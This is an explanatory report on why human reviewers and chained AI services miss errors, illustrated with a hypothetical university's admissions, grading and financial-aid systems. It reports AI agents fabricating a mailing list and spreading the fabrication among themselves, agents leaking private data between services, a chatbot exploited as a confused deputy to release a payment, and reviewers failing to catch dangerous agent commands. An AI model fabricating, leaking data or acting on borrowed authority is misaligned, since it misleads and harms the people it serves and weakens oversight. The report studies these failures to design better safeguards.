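There is also no good evidence for any particular number. A limit of 50 prompts per session might have prevented the late drop to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, but they were missing about five in six well before their 50th prompt.

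## Do experts notice when an AI recommendation is wrong?

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter queues and more rest would not prevent every bad approval. Psychologists offer two other explanations for why people accept wrong suggestions, and both can affect a careful reviewer on the first case of the day.

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first figure or suggestion one sees. A lecturer who sees a proposed mark of 55 before reading an essay will probably settle closer to 55 than they would have alone, whether it came from software or a colleague. With automation bias, the lecturer accepts the 55 because a machine produced it, even if the essay plainly deserves more. Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests, so it should be weakest on the first few, when anchoring and automation bias can already affect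 the lecturer.

Researchers need different comparisons to measure fatigue, anchoring and automation bias. For fatigue, they compare a person's early reviews with later ones. For anchoring, they show people the same case with and without a suggestion. For automation bias, they keep the suggestion the same and change only who people are told made it.

### The experiment with Greek teachers

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) recruited 1,339 working schoolteachers across Greece and varied where a mark supposedly came from. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

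Each teacher saw a student's answer to one exercise from the teacher's own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. A bulleted list showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the survey attributed either to a colleague or to an AI grading system. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The recommended mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and one was incorrect, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2. A computer randomly assigned each teacher a version and a label. Teachers did not have to find the student's mistakes, because the list gave them. The survey took about seven minutes, so fatigue can hardly have affected the results.

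Goulas and colleagues measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points away.

| Version | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 is too low | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 is too high | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

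The last column adjusts for teacher characteristics such as subject, county, age and experience. After this adjustment, the unfairness remaining in harsh marks was 0.30 higher under the AI label, a 22% increase from 1.38. The unadjusted difference was 0.20, or about 14%.

The label made no clear difference for lenient marks, although the interval for that estimate is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of all the teachers together, however, the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

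Much of the error remained under either label, and that matters more than which label teachers saw. The suggested score of 5 was 3 points from the fair mark. Even with the answers in front of them, teachers gave marks that were between 1.4 and 1.9 points away on average. Anchoring on the 5 is a likely reason. But no group marked the work without a suggested score, and some teachers may have thought that an answer with one wrong part in five deserved a 7. Another registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), includes a group with no AI suggestion, but its registry entry lists no results.

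The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these group differences are uncertain, but a university that asks its keenest AI users to check the AI may be choosing the wrong people.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers respected a harsh mark more when it was labelled as coming from a machine because they took strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability could account for 73% of the label's effect, and ratings of its responsibility for 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. This explanation is less certain than the main result because teachers gave the ratings after marking, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify having left its mark low.

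The same teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says this distrust had not made them more vigilant. That is true of the group as a whole, but it doesn't show that the most distrustful teachers deferred to the AI as much as the others.

An effect of 0.3 points in 10 equals three marks in 100, which matters mostly near a grade boundary. Real AI graders also seem to err more often on the generous side. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that the software marked handwritten university exams about two thirds of a mark above human markers, even with detailed marking criteria, and that two marks on a 20-mark exam could change a student's grade category. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*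 describes the same tendency in essays. Harsh errors may therefore be rarer. Students also have a reason to appeal a mark that is too low, but are unlikely to complain about one that is too high.

### Which errors people catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task similar to checking a transcript. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted known errors among them.

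How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with a spelling-type mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counted as valid, although the rules were on the screen.

Eastmere's credit officer would meet both kinds of error. If the transcript evaluator turns a 73 into a 37, most people will notice when they compare the two documents. If it counts a statistics course towards a requirement that the course does not meet, the officer has to know the rule and think to apply it to catch the error. When an AI service rarely misreads a digit, most of its errors will be errors of judgment, which people are worse at finding.

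Several things a manager might try made little difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy, though it was only 75 pence. Starting with three wrong figures rather than three right ones did not make people more wary. When people had to type in the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A university form that requires a written reason for overriding the AI, but not for agreeing with it, may have the same effect.

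The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Many had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This fits the Greek finding about technologically confident teachers better than it fits the remark that distrust doesn't help.

Wrong advice misled Beck and colleagues' workers, who were not experts in emissions reporting, and it also misleads experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures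 were 80% and 20%.

Experience helped a lot, but even the best group got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions helped produce the higher figures. The radiologists also saw far more errors than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

An AI service can also mislead experts by failing to flag something. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The equivalent at Eastmere is a struggling student whom the early-alert model labels low-risk. The adviser gets no warning to assess and, if they rely on the labels, may never open the student's file.

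In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert, so not all of these results point to a special trust in machines. Seeing any recommendation first may cause most of the harm, and the AI label may add to it in some situations, such as the harsh marks in Greece.

### Experts who ignore good advice

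Experts sometimes give AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that this kept AI predictions from improving professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence.

Doctors had a similar problem with GPT-4. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to the model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors failed to benefit, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

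A university's reviewers therefore need to tell good AI recommendations from bad ones, which is harder than being generally strict or generally trusting. Telling them to distrust the AI won't solve the problem, because if they reject more of everything, they will also reject sound recommendations, and the students concerned will be no better off.

Some combinations of people and AI do work well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, also covered in Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. It cut the reading workload by 44%, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse.

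The most encouraging university example is a trial in an American economics course with 354 students, reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave 11 teaching assistants a tool that suggested feedback on essays. For each marking criterion, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. It left the boxes for the final comments and scores empty, so the teaching assistant had to decide what to enter.

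Students who received this feedback wrote better revisions than those whose assistants worked without AI, by half a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 70th. Scores on a later test did not differ. The assistants reported that they could easily spot and correct the AI's mistakes, but Lu and colleagues did not plant errors to find out how many they missed. The trial is therefore better evidence for this way of giving feedback than for people's ability to catch errors.

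Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but a doctor checking a complete diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Lu and colleagues' highlighted sentences and the difference between wrong digits and misapplied rules. By that standard, Eastmere's AI-text detector is a poor candidate for human review, because an officer who sees a score of 87% may find nothing in the essay to confirm or refute it.

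### Does relying on AI erode the skill to check it?

In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in increasingly automated factories and other plants. Engineers automate the work they know how to automate and leave a person to monitor the plant and take over when something goes wrong. But that person seldom practises the work, so their skill declines, and they know less about what the plant is currently doing. When they have to intervene, the situation is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than before.

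Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. An automated system can therefore appear easy to supervise for years, because its supervisors still have skills that the institution no longer teaches.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop that arises because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired or less skilled reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to check.

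One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good argument that overseeing agents is harder, but it does not establish that people lose the skill to do it. Some of the evidence on skill loss is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

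Colonoscopy offers better measurements because hospitals record how often each doctor finds a growth. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. The study covered only procedures that the doctors performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall, since nobody assigned doctors or patients at random.

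A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
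| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they were using AI. Once it was turned off, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better or worse than before they had used it. The experienced doctors' results barely changed throughout.

The Norwegian results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The two studies also counted different things. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, AI helped mainly with finding small growths, many of them 5 mm or less, so the Norwegian measure could have missed a loss of skill in finding the smallest. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed at most 25 procedures each in the last phase.

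On this evidence, a few months of AI use may weaken experts' unaided skill, but does not always. Neither study lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's worry about successors. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. A teaching assistant who starts work at Eastmere next year may never mark an essay without first seeing a proposed score.

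### What helps reviewers catch errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This keeps the AI's answer from influencing their first judgment and leaves a record of when it changed their minds. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways to make people think before they accept an answer, including a short wait. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI answers more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

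Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation still have to do the work in full. A lecturer who marks every essay this way gains a second marker but saves no time. Virginia Tech saves time on admissions essays only because it used to have two human readers. Eastmere's overloaded reviewers could not judge most essays first. Lu and colleagues' empty boxes are a less time-consuming compromise that prevents one-click approval, although the assistant still sees the suggestion first.

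Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, but the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is partly because software can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Many explanations are also approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction, and Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. An explanation is more useful if it directs the reviewer to something they can check, such as the line of a transcript that a grade was based on.

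Training has not solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

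The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the doctors immune. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on this idea. A university could similarly use its own records to show credit officers cases where they had approved a misapplied rule.

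Rotation has less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and having them regularly work without AI. They did not test either measure. The Norwegian trial included a period without AI but found no loss of skill, so it cannot show whether such periods restore lost skill.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to weigh AI predictions correctly, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. The Swedish mammography results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some tasks. Even so, having people handle some cases without AI helps a university keep staff in practice, train new staff, and obtain marks that no AI suggestion has influenced.

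Eastmere could, for example, have lecturers mark one assignment in each course without the grading assistant, and then run the assistant on the same essays. This would save no marking time on that assignment. Where the two marks differed widely, a second lecturer who had seen neither mark could read the essay, since the first lecturer might be wrong.

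## How do errors spread between services that each passed review?

Eastmere's committee tested each of its eight services before approving it. Testing every pair as well would take n(n − 1)/2 more tests for n services, or 28 for Eastmere's eight. A ninth service would add eight more pairs.

At Eastmere, 11 of the 28 pairs exchange information. They do so through 13 handoffs, because two pairs pass results in both directions. A service can also affect another indirectly. A transcript can influence the financial-aid agent by five routes, one direct and four through up to three other services. Testing services in pairs would miss a fault that appears only along a longer route, or only for an unusual student.

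An emergent interaction fault arises when services act together, and testing each one alone would not reveal it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so checking components cannot replace checking the system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes this in part to each agent's limited information, and adds that a software update to one agent can change how the whole system behaves. Eastmere's approvals therefore become less reliable each time a vendor updates one of the eight services.

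There is no good evidence from universities. The studies that measure these faults used programming tasks, exam questions and invented office work, and none followed a chain of services at a university. The closest real case may be the nursing student at ACU, but there the consequences of a misconduct allegation spread from one office to the next through staff and ordinary records. Universities may also have had such faults without recognising them. An office that finds a wrong aid award will probably correct it as a clerical error unless somebody can see which services contributed to it.

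### A grade without its scale

Joana, an invented student, transfers to Eastmere from a German university with an average grade of 2.3. German grades run from 1.0, the best, to 5.0, a fail, so 2.3 is a good result. At Eastmere, 5 is the best grade and 2 is the lowest pass. The transcript evaluator copies the 2.3 correctly into its standard record, which has no field for the scale. The application reader treats the number as an Eastmere grade and describes Joana as a student who barely passed.

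Both services did well in their tests. The committee checked whether the evaluator copied grades accurately and tested the reader on domestic applicants, for whom the scale never mattered. The credit officer compares the transcript with the record, sees 2.3 on both and approves it.

A service may also make up details missing from a request. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical contractor who asks a chatbot to arrange a conference trip. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without specifying a departure airport or ticket class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

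In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of AI agents working together, mostly on coding and mathematics, and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 32% were miscoordination between agents.

Only a small part of that third resembles Joana's missing scale. Withholding information accounts for 0.85% of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%. The rest of the miscoordination includes cases where agents drifted from the task, acted against their own stated reasoning, or guessed when they should have asked. The application reader arguably guessed too. The records come from older models and from work unlike admissions, so miscoordination may not account for a third of a university's failures.

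The usual remedy is a structured handoff, in which the sending service fills in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free text. If a required field is empty, the receiving service stops and requests the missing information. In Joana's case, a required field for the grading scale would have prevented the error.

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested structured handoffs in a chain of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and exam subjects, first with plain handoffs and then with a consistent format and a check on each agent's output.

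The structured version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, equally accurate in two and slightly less accurate in five. The largest gain came on the programming questions, where the accuracy of a chain of three Claude agents rose from 61% to 98%. On the logic questions, most changes were smaller than three percentage points. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and could take more than 20 seconds to answer.

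Gemini working alone did about as well as the best chain on all three sets of questions. When one service can do a whole job, using it alone may be better than trying to improve the handoff between services. Universities often can't do this because their services come from different vendors and do different jobs for different offices.

Fixed fields also work only if somebody foresees what the next service will need. Eastmere's evaluator had no field for the scale because nobody had thought about foreign grades. A field can also contain a wrong value in the right format. *ToMAS* (2026) points out that agents often fail to combine information even after exchanging it successfully, which no message format will fix. Cemri and colleagues likewise think better message formats are not enough by themselves.

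### How the mistake reaches Joana's grant

Eastmere still admits Joana, because her course has spare places. But the misread grade continues to affect her.

| Service | Output about Joana | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript evaluator | Average grade of 2.3, with no scale | The same 2.3 on the German transcript |
| Application reader | Low score, with a note about weak preparation | A low score that fits an average of 2.3 |
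| Early-alert model | High risk of dropping out | A high-risk label for a student with a low admissions score |
| Advising chatbot | Proposal to take 40 credits this year instead of 60 | A lighter load for a high-risk student |
| Financial-aid agent | Award reduced from €3,000 to €2,000 | An award in proportion to 40 credits |

Five people approve these outputs, and each output is plausible given the one before it. Only the credit officer looks at the German transcript. If the credit officer has a 40% chance of noticing the error and nobody else has a realistic chance, 60% of such errors survive all five approvals. If every approver had an independent 40% chance, only about 8% would survive.

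Later data may then appear to prove the early-alert model right. Joana earns credits more slowly because she is taking fewer courses, and she works evenings to replace the missing €1,000. Her marks fall, and the model raises her risk level again. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes this as a general problem, in which predictions change later data once people act on them.

Barrak's experiment suggests that later services can correct many early mistakes, although Reid and colleagues cite it as evidence that only a small fraction get corrected. When GPT-4o was the planner on the exam questions, it got 213 of 526 answers wrong. The accuracy of the finished chains implies that only about 84 final answers were wrong, so the later agents removed roughly three fifths of the errors. Barrak reports repair rates of 1% to 10%, but these appear to be shares of all the questions, including those the planner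 had answered correctly.

Eastmere's services are less able to correct errors. Barrak's executor and critic received the original question each time, so they could solve it again. The financial-aid agent receives a risk level and a number of credits, and nobody could tell from those that a grade was German.

Later services may also not try to fix earlier errors. In a forecasting example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a chain produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

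### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* takes its title from the goal they received in May 2025.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that when four AI agents started inviting people, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

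The agents ran for about two hours a day, so each lost around eight hours. AI Digest reports that they eventually gave up on their own, while Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in.

Much of the damage came from the empty file, which gave the list o3 had invented a name and a location. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Meanwhile, none of the other agents used the real artwork Gemini had made for the event, though it had emailed a picture to all of them.

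This is one incident with 2025 models in a loosely supervised experiment. AI Digest puts part of the blame on o3, which made things up more often than the other models. But the others recorded those fabrications in their own memories, and models from three companies failed to correct one another. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later episode in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of which contained errors or fabrications.

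Something similar could happen in university research. Suppose a doctoral student at Eastmere asks an AI tool to summarise studies of sleep deprivation, and the tool invents a study in which 400 teenagers took part without distress. The student cites the study in a report, which the university's research repository stores. A second researcher's AI search tool finds the report and repeats the claim in a grant proposal, which also goes into the repository.

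A third researcher then applies for ethics approval to keep teenagers awake overnight, citing both documents. The ethics pre-screener finds them in the repository and recommends a quick review. The secretary of the ethics committee checks the two references and confirms that both exist. The claim looks better supported with each copy because it now rests on real Eastmere documents instead of a study that nobody could find.

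Provenance marks are meant to prevent this by recording where information came from, who or what created it, and whether anybody has verified it. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents give verified records more weight than generated ones. In the sleep example, the first report's claim would carry a mark such as "AI summary, original study not checked", and the pre-screener could refuse to rely on the claim.

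The verification mark has to survive every later copy and summary, which is difficult. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents summarise their own records until only the conclusion remains, which the next agent accepts as given. The mark is also only as reliable as the review behind it, and might make an error more persuasive if a tired reviewer approved the AI summary in a few seconds.

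Provenance would not have helped Joana, because her 2.3 came from an official transcript and a credit officer had confirmed it.

### Checking the result against the original task

A check at the end of the chain might have helped her. Somebody would go back to her original documents and ask whether this is the right award for her, rather than whether it fits the course load. When Cemri and colleagues added a similar check against the overall goal to one software development system, its success rate rose by 15.6%.

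A programmer can run the finished program to see whether it does what the customer asked for, but an aid award has no such test, so the checker has to decide what the original task was. The financial-aid agent did its job perfectly if the task was to match the award to 40 credits, but failed if the task was to support a capable student through her degree. Nobody wrote down the broader task when the committee approved the services one by one.

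The check also has to use the original documents. A checker who reads only the early-alert label and the course plan will find that they agree, because both come from the same misread grade. Checking every student's transcript would repeat much of the work the services were supposed to save. Eastmere could check transcripts for a sample of students, or when an award changes by a large amount.

Agreement between services can be misleading for another reason too: they may make the same mistakes independently if they use the same underlying model.

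### When accurate information reaches the wrong person

Joana tells the advising chatbot that she has started seeing a counsellor. The chatbot informs the financial-aid agent about her lighter course load and includes a summary of the conversation. The agent needs a new income statement from her father, so it writes to him and explains that his daughter is taking fewer courses for mental-health reasons. An officer at Eastmere approves awards and holds, but not requests for documents, so nobody reads the letter before it goes out.

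Every statement in the letter is true. The chatbot had permission to discuss Joana's health with her, and the agent had permission to write to her father. The error was moving her health information from the chatbot conversation into the letter.

Language models were already making this kind of mistake before they worked in groups. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 20 fictional meetings written with GPT-4's help. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, before the colleague joins. The model then has to summarise the meeting for everyone who attended. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, despite instructions to protect privacy.

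The models could often identify the relevant rule. In a separate set of stories, GPT-4 answered wrongly in 6% of cases when researchers asked whether sharing a secret was acceptable, but it revealed the secret in 22% when it had to write what a character should say. Both figures count a case as a failure if the model failed at least once in ten attempts.

Those tests used one model at a time. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined groups of agents in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent a harmless appointment confirmation, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

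Across the scenarios, private data leaked into final outputs at a rate of 27.2% and into messages between agents at 68.8%. A reviewer who read only the final outputs would have missed the leak in about three fifths of the runs that had one. El Yagoubi and colleagues count as a leak any sensitive information that the receiving agent doesn't need, even if no outsider sees it, so Joana's conversation would count as leaked as soon as the chatbot sent the summary. This strict standard is reasonable for a university subject to EU law, which requires institutions to limit the personal data they use, but a run with a leak did not necessarily harm anyone.

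Merging the services into one might not solve the problem. A single agent doing the whole job leaked private data into its final output more often than multiple agents did, at a rate of 43.2%.

A leak that is rare in one test may become common with use. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models an average of 147 facts about each of ten invented people and had the models write messages to doctors, employers, landlords and others. With one task per person, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts that it should sometimes have withheld. Over 40 tasks, it leaked 9.6% at least once. Running every task five times raised the figure to 25.1%.

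GPT-5 gave one recipient, a financial aid office, 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and 14.3% of those it did not need. Newer models may do better, but given the growth from 0.1% to 25.1%, a committee that tests a service on a few tasks may see no leaks and then approve it for thousands.

The simplest protection is to send less data. The chatbot could send the financial-aid agent a student number and a credit count of 40, with no field for the reason. Reid and colleagues also describe a system in which agents work with placeholders instead of private data. A separate program inserts the data at the end if the recipient has permission to see it.

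Somebody still has to decide what each recipient needs to know, and that can depend on the case. Eastmere might protect a student's full award if illness forced her to take fewer courses. The aid office would then need to know that Joana had a health reason, but her father would not. *PiSAs* (2026) found that, in systems with several users, a larger share of the disclosures to the wrong user involved information appropriate for the task. A filter that removes only irrelevant details would miss those disclosures.

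Telling the model to be careful is not a good substitute. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that privacy instructions made models share everything or nothing instead of distinguishing between recipients. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of improper disclosure in their comparison, 14.8%, but conveyed only 44% of the facts recipients needed.

### Borrowed permissions

The advising chatbot cannot change payments. The financial-aid agent needs an officer's approval to place a hold on a payment, but it may lift a hold by itself once a missing document arrives.

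A student with a hold falsely tells the chatbot that he has sent the document. The chatbot cannot lift the hold, so it sends the agent a message: "Document received, please release the payment." The agent accepts the message because it comes from another university service, and pays out €1,500. Neither service exceeded its permissions, yet the student used the chatbot to obtain a payment that the chatbot had no authority to release.

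Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, after the programmer Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. It describes a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write in a protected directory. A user who lacked permission to change the billing file in that directory asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

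Reid and colleagues argue that agents built on language models are especially vulnerable, because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. This is plausible, but they offer no incident or measurement to show how often it happens. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it.

They recommend narrowing permissions whenever one agent gives another a task, so that the second can do only what the task requires. They also recommend checking authority again at every sensitive step, especially after a handoff or a delay. At Eastmere, the records system would not lift the hold until the document itself was on file, regardless of the chatbot's message. If an officer withdrew a permission halfway through a task, the agent would have to stop instead of finishing under the old permission.

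These checks require each service to have its own identity. If all eight services log in to the student-records system through one shared account, the system cannot distinguish the chatbot's requests from the financial-aid agent's. Each request must also identify the person the service is acting for, since the chatbot acts for thousands of students.

Software can do most of this checking in a fraction of a second. If Eastmere asked a person to renew permission at each step, reviewers who already have only about 65 seconds per item would get more prompts. A permission check also shows only that a service may act, so it can't catch factual errors. Joana's reduced award would pass because the agent had authority to draft it and the officer had authority to sign it.

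## Are the judgments of several AI services independent?

An institution that thinks one AI service may be wrong can ask a second one. Suppose Eastmere adds a new AI reader to admissions alongside the old one. Both score every application, and an officer opens the file only if the two disagree. Virginia Tech scores applicants' essays in a similar way, but one of its two readers is a person.

Suppose also that 1,000 applications contain a serious problem, such as a forged reference, and that each reader misses 10% of them. The number that gets past both depends on whether they miss the same ones.

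| Out of 1,000 faulty applications | Independent readers | Readers with correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| The old reader misses | 100 | 100 |
| The new reader misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 50 |

The calculation behind the last row is:

P(both miss) = P(old misses) × P(new misses, given that old missed)

If the readers' errors are independent, the new reader misses 10% of the problems the old one missed, so both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of all problems. If the new reader misses half of the problems the old one missed, both miss 10% × 50% = 5%. Testing each reader separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 100 applications in both columns. With correlated errors, the new reader catches 94% of the problems the old one caught, but only half of those the old one missed.

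In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 software testers, even people and an AI classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands overall, but 95% (110 of 116) of those that the classifier missed.

Eastmere could measure the overlap by giving both readers the same applications with known errors, but it would need many of them for a precise estimate. With 200 such applications, the old reader would miss about 20. If the new reader missed 10 of those 20, the true share of the old reader's misses that the new reader also misses could be anywhere from roughly 27% to 73%. That would still rule out the 10% expected if their misses were independent.

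Two services can also agree because neither distinguishes good work from bad. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o write complete reviews of papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. At the conference with a ten-point scale, almost all of its ratings were between 6 and 7, whatever human reviewers thought of the paper. Two reviewers like that would agree about nearly every paper, but their agreement would be no evidence of a paper's quality.

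In a study described by Times Higher Education, researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. ChatGPT tended to give weak essays higher marks than human markers did, and strong essays lower marks. Comparing the two versions' marks only with each other would probably have missed much of this error.

Two services with matching average scores may still judge students differently. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared five AI systems with expert markers of university essays. Systems with similar overall accuracy could score individual criteria very differently. DeepSeek v2 had little average bias, but its scores had almost no correlation with the experts' judgments.

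### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second test of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

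Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

The 60% is the share of joint errors on which two models chose the same wrong answer. The formula above requires the rate at which joint errors happen, so the 60% can't be used in it to conclude that Eastmere's two readers would both miss 6% of faulty applications.

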